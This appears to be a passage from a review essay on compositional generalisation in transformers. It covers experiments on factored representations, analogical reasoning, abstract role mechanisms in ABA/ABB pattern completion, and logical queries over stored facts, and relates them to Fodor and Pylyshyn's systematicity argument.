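Separate short lists lose the kind of dependency between answers that a logical relation creates. Suppose Ana and Fay are equally likely to be Ben's parent, and whoever is Ben's parent must also be Cleo's grandparent. Each list would give Ana and Fay 50%. Multiplying these probabilities would give a 25% chance that Ana is Ben's parent and Fay is Cleo's grandparent, which is impossible.

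Shai and colleagues tested small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes. Each token combined one output from every process into a single number from 0 to 431, so the models were not given the separate outputs. Tracking the processes separately would take 10 dimensions, compared with 242 for tracking all their combinations jointly. Eleven dimensions explained 95% of the variation in the trained models' hidden states, and each process had its own nearly perpendicular subspace. Larger models with enough dimensions to track the combinations jointly gave similar results. Recurrent networks also tended to represent the processes separately, though less consistently.

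The researchers then kept the processes independent but replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so its beliefs about the processes become linked. The models still compressed their representations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though this made their predictions worse. With a lot of noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information. Training thus seems to favour representing the processes separately early on, whether or not this fits the data. But these experiments measured the shape of the representations, not the models' answers on withheld combinations.

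### Matching one domain to another

Analogy requires a model to recognise that two sets of facts have the same structure. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers two groups of entities with matching relations. The groups were like two families, Ana, Ben and Cleo in one and Fay, Gus and Hal in the other, whose members are related in the same way. The training data stated most of the correspondences, such as that Ana corresponds to Fay, and the models had to infer the rest.

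The models first memorised the training data, then learned to combine familiar facts in new ways, and only later inferred the missing correspondences. By then, the embeddings of the two groups had lined up, so the models could get from an entity to its counterpart by adding a fixed vector. The researchers found signs of the same alignment across the layers of pretrained language models.

This ability was fragile. It didn't appear when there were too few relations or when the researchers withheld 90% of the correspondences. Moderate weight decay made it appear sooner, but strong weight decay prevented it. Models with 128 or 256 dimensions were more likely to learn it than models with 64 or 512. The ability to combine facts was much less sensitive to these choices.

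The default experiment is also easier than most real analogies. Each group had only ten entities, which gives 90 ordered pairs, and each pair's relation was drawn from a set of 10,000. Almost every relation used linked just one pair in each group, so its name nearly identified the matching pair in the other group. A relation like "parent of" links many pairs, so its name doesn't single out a match. There were also only ten correspondences, so withholding 10% of them would leave only one to test in each run.

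### What drives symbolic mechanisms

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) compared the effects of training data and architecture. Each prompt gave an example of an ABA or ABB pattern, followed by two new tokens, and the model had to complete the pattern. For instance, "cat dog dog, sun moon" should continue with "moon". Earlier work on pretrained language models had found attention heads that represent a token's abstract role, A or B, regardless of which token fills it. Li and Webb found similar heads in transformers they trained from scratch.

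To measure how much a model relied on such roles, they calculated the average hidden state at the example's third token under each pattern. They then subtracted one average and added the other, without changing the prompt. The flip rate is how often this made the model give the answer for the opposite pattern.

| What they varied | Least diverse setting | Flip rate | More diverse setting | Flip rate |
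|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Share of tokens restricted to one role | 100% | Near 0% | None | 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The first row is the least informative, because models trained on very few examples didn't learn the task. The second row is more informative. When every token appeared in only one role during training, the models still answered new prompts of the same kind almost perfectly, but the intervention hardly ever changed their answers. Much longer training also raised the flip rate for models with small vocabularies, in a delayed change resembling grokking.

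Changing the architecture made much less difference. Flip rates stayed at 100% when the researchers gave each position its own feed-forward weights, or made queries, keys and values identical. They were about 90% when a small network replaced the usual attention score. Even a plain feed-forward network with no attention reached 100%, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to learn the task. The researchers found similar effects in a second task, which required models to match each person in the prompt with the right attribute.

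The flip rate doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour, however. Li and Webb also tested models on prompts that put tokens in the opposite role from the one they had in training. Models with a 100-token vocabulary failed if they had seen every token in only one role, but models with large vocabularies succeeded even under this restriction. Yet restricting every token had also reduced the flip rate to near zero in an experiment where it started high, which suggests that the models in that experiment had a large vocabulary too. If they are comparable to the models that succeeded, some models generalised systematically without the representation that the intervention was designed to detect.

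### New questions about stored facts

The patterns in Li and Webb's task were always in the prompt. In *Enhancing Transformers for Generalizable First-Order Logical Entailment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead studied logical queries about facts stored in a model's weights, such as a query for everyone who is a child of Ana and not a parent of Cleo. They examined both unfamiliar facts and unfamiliar types of query.

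Transformers did better than earlier methods designed for such questions, though their performance depended on how the researchers wrote the queries and on architectural details such as how the model represented positions. TEGA, a modified transformer that takes the query's logic into account, did significantly better still. Its improvement suggests that architecture matters more here than it did for ABA and ABB. However, beating earlier methods doesn't show that the models applied the connectives consistently.

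### Architecture or training data?

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the mind's architecture must explain why thought is systematic. Some of Li and Webb's transformers show that the transformer architecture does not guarantee systematicity. Models trained on 100 tokens with strict roles completed patterns almost perfectly when each token kept its usual role, but failed when the roles changed. The same architecture handled the changed roles when its training data was more varied.

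The training data isn't a complete explanation either. The parity and SCAN examples determined a general program, in the sense that they tested every rule in it, but ordinary training didn't find that program. On two-hop questions, standard transformers failed to combine facts they had seen only in isolation, while models that reused their layers succeeded with the same kind of data. Li and Webb's result for plain feed-forward networks comes from prompts of only five tokens in fixed positions. A network with separate weights for every position might struggle to apply one rule throughout a longer text.

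Architecture may matter less for applying a rule to items in the prompt than for chaining stored facts, because varied examples can make every shortcut unreliable when the items are in the prompt. Chaining also depends on the layers at which each fact is available.

Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably not accept varied training data as an explanation of human thought. They wanted a theory that rules out a mind that can think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Training on varied data only makes such a mind unlikely. Uselis and colleagues' theorem supports one part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, because it shows that a certain kind of reliable generalisation requires reusable parts. But those parts are directions in a vector that a linear readout can separate, which is closer to van Gelder's functional compositionality than to a string of symbols.
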